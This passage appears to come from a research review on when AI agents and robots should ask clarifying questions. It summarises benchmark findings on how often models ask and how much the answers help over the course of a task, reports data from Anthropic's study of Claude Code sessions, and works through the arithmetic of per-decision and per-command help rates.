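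In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three later models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each through 100 sessions of incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but every task lacked something, so 52% is too high only if around half of the gaps were harmless.

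Benchmarks also differ in the instructions they give the agent. *ClarEval* (2026) instructs the agent to ask clarifying questions if a coding task is ambiguous or incomplete. Its results therefore show how well agents ask when told to, but are weak evidence of whether they would ask on their own.

### How much the answers help

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions, every model solved significantly more of the shortened issues, with a relative gain of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, compared with 59% for DeepSeek and 54% for Llama. However, Claude Sonnet 4 took more steps when it asked questions, averaging 75 compared with 65 without them.

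More questions didn't necessarily bring more information. Qwen asked 6.0 questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but by one measure they gained almost the same amount of information from the answers (0.179 and 0.171). The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen and DeepSeek asked immediately, including about details that were in the code. A robot can check its map and cameras before asking a person.

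Gulati and colleagues measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They ran agents on 84 incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at a fixed point, whether or not the agent would have asked. The table shows results for tasks that use software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the information arrived | Goal was missing | Input was missing |
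|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that doesn't know the goal should ask almost immediately, because most of its later work depends on the answer. A missing input, such as which data source to use, affects fewer steps, and the agent can sometimes find it by exploring. Gulati and colleagues conclude that providing a missing input remains useful until about halfway through the task, but providing it 30% of the way through raises the success rate only from 0.33 to 0.36. Some of these averages are based on very few cases.

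In their code repair results, when a rule or limit was missing, an answer 90% of the way through the task still gave a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 with no answer. This contradicts their statement that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

When the agents could choose for themselves, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked at 50%. By then, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value. A robot can therefore safely start before asking only if its first steps are the same under every reading of the command. An agent that hasn't noticed the ambiguity will treat the first steps of its own reading as if every reading shared them.

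### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that features such as a planning mode may have affected the results.

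Many of these stops were unrelated to ambiguity. Claude, which also sorted the data, attributed 35% of them to offering a choice between approaches, 21% to gathering test results or diagnostic information, 13% to clarifying vague or incomplete requests, 12% to requesting passwords or access, and 11% to getting approval. Users interrupted most often to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions probably supplied information that the agent should have asked for.

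Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. They also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Experienced users seem to prefer correcting the agent to approving everything in advance, which works well when mistakes are easy to undo. On Anthropic's public API, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. The share could be much higher for a robot that carries soup and throws out boxes.

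### What a low help rate can hide

A robot can have a low help rate per decision and still interrupt most commands. Suppose each command involves 20 decisions and the robot asks for help with 5% of them, or one question per command on average. The share of commands it interrupts depends on how those questions are spread across commands.

| Distribution of questions | Commands interrupted | Questions per interrupted command |
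|---|---|---|
| One in every command | 100% | 1 |
| Independent across decisions | 64% | 1.6 |
| Concentrated in a few hard commands | 10% | 10 |

If decisions are independent, the share of commands interrupted by at least one question is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, where h is the help rate per decision and n is the number of decisions. This is why ConformalNL2LTL's help rate is 0.378% for symbols but 4% for formulas. Splitting a task into smaller decisions lowers the help rate per decision without reducing the number of questions the user has to answer.

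A rate per command has the opposite weakness, because it counts a command with ten questions the same as a command with one. Neither rate measures how long the questions took to answer or whether they were necessary.

Help rates, even accurate ones, are not enough to determine which of two robots is better. Suppose one robot asks a single question on 10% of commands and gets 5% of commands wrong, while another asks one on 30% and gets 3% wrong. If each question counts as a loss of 1 and each mistake as a loss of L, their average losses per command are 0.1 + 0.05L and 0.3 + 0.03L. The second robot is better when a mistake is more than ten times as bad as a question.
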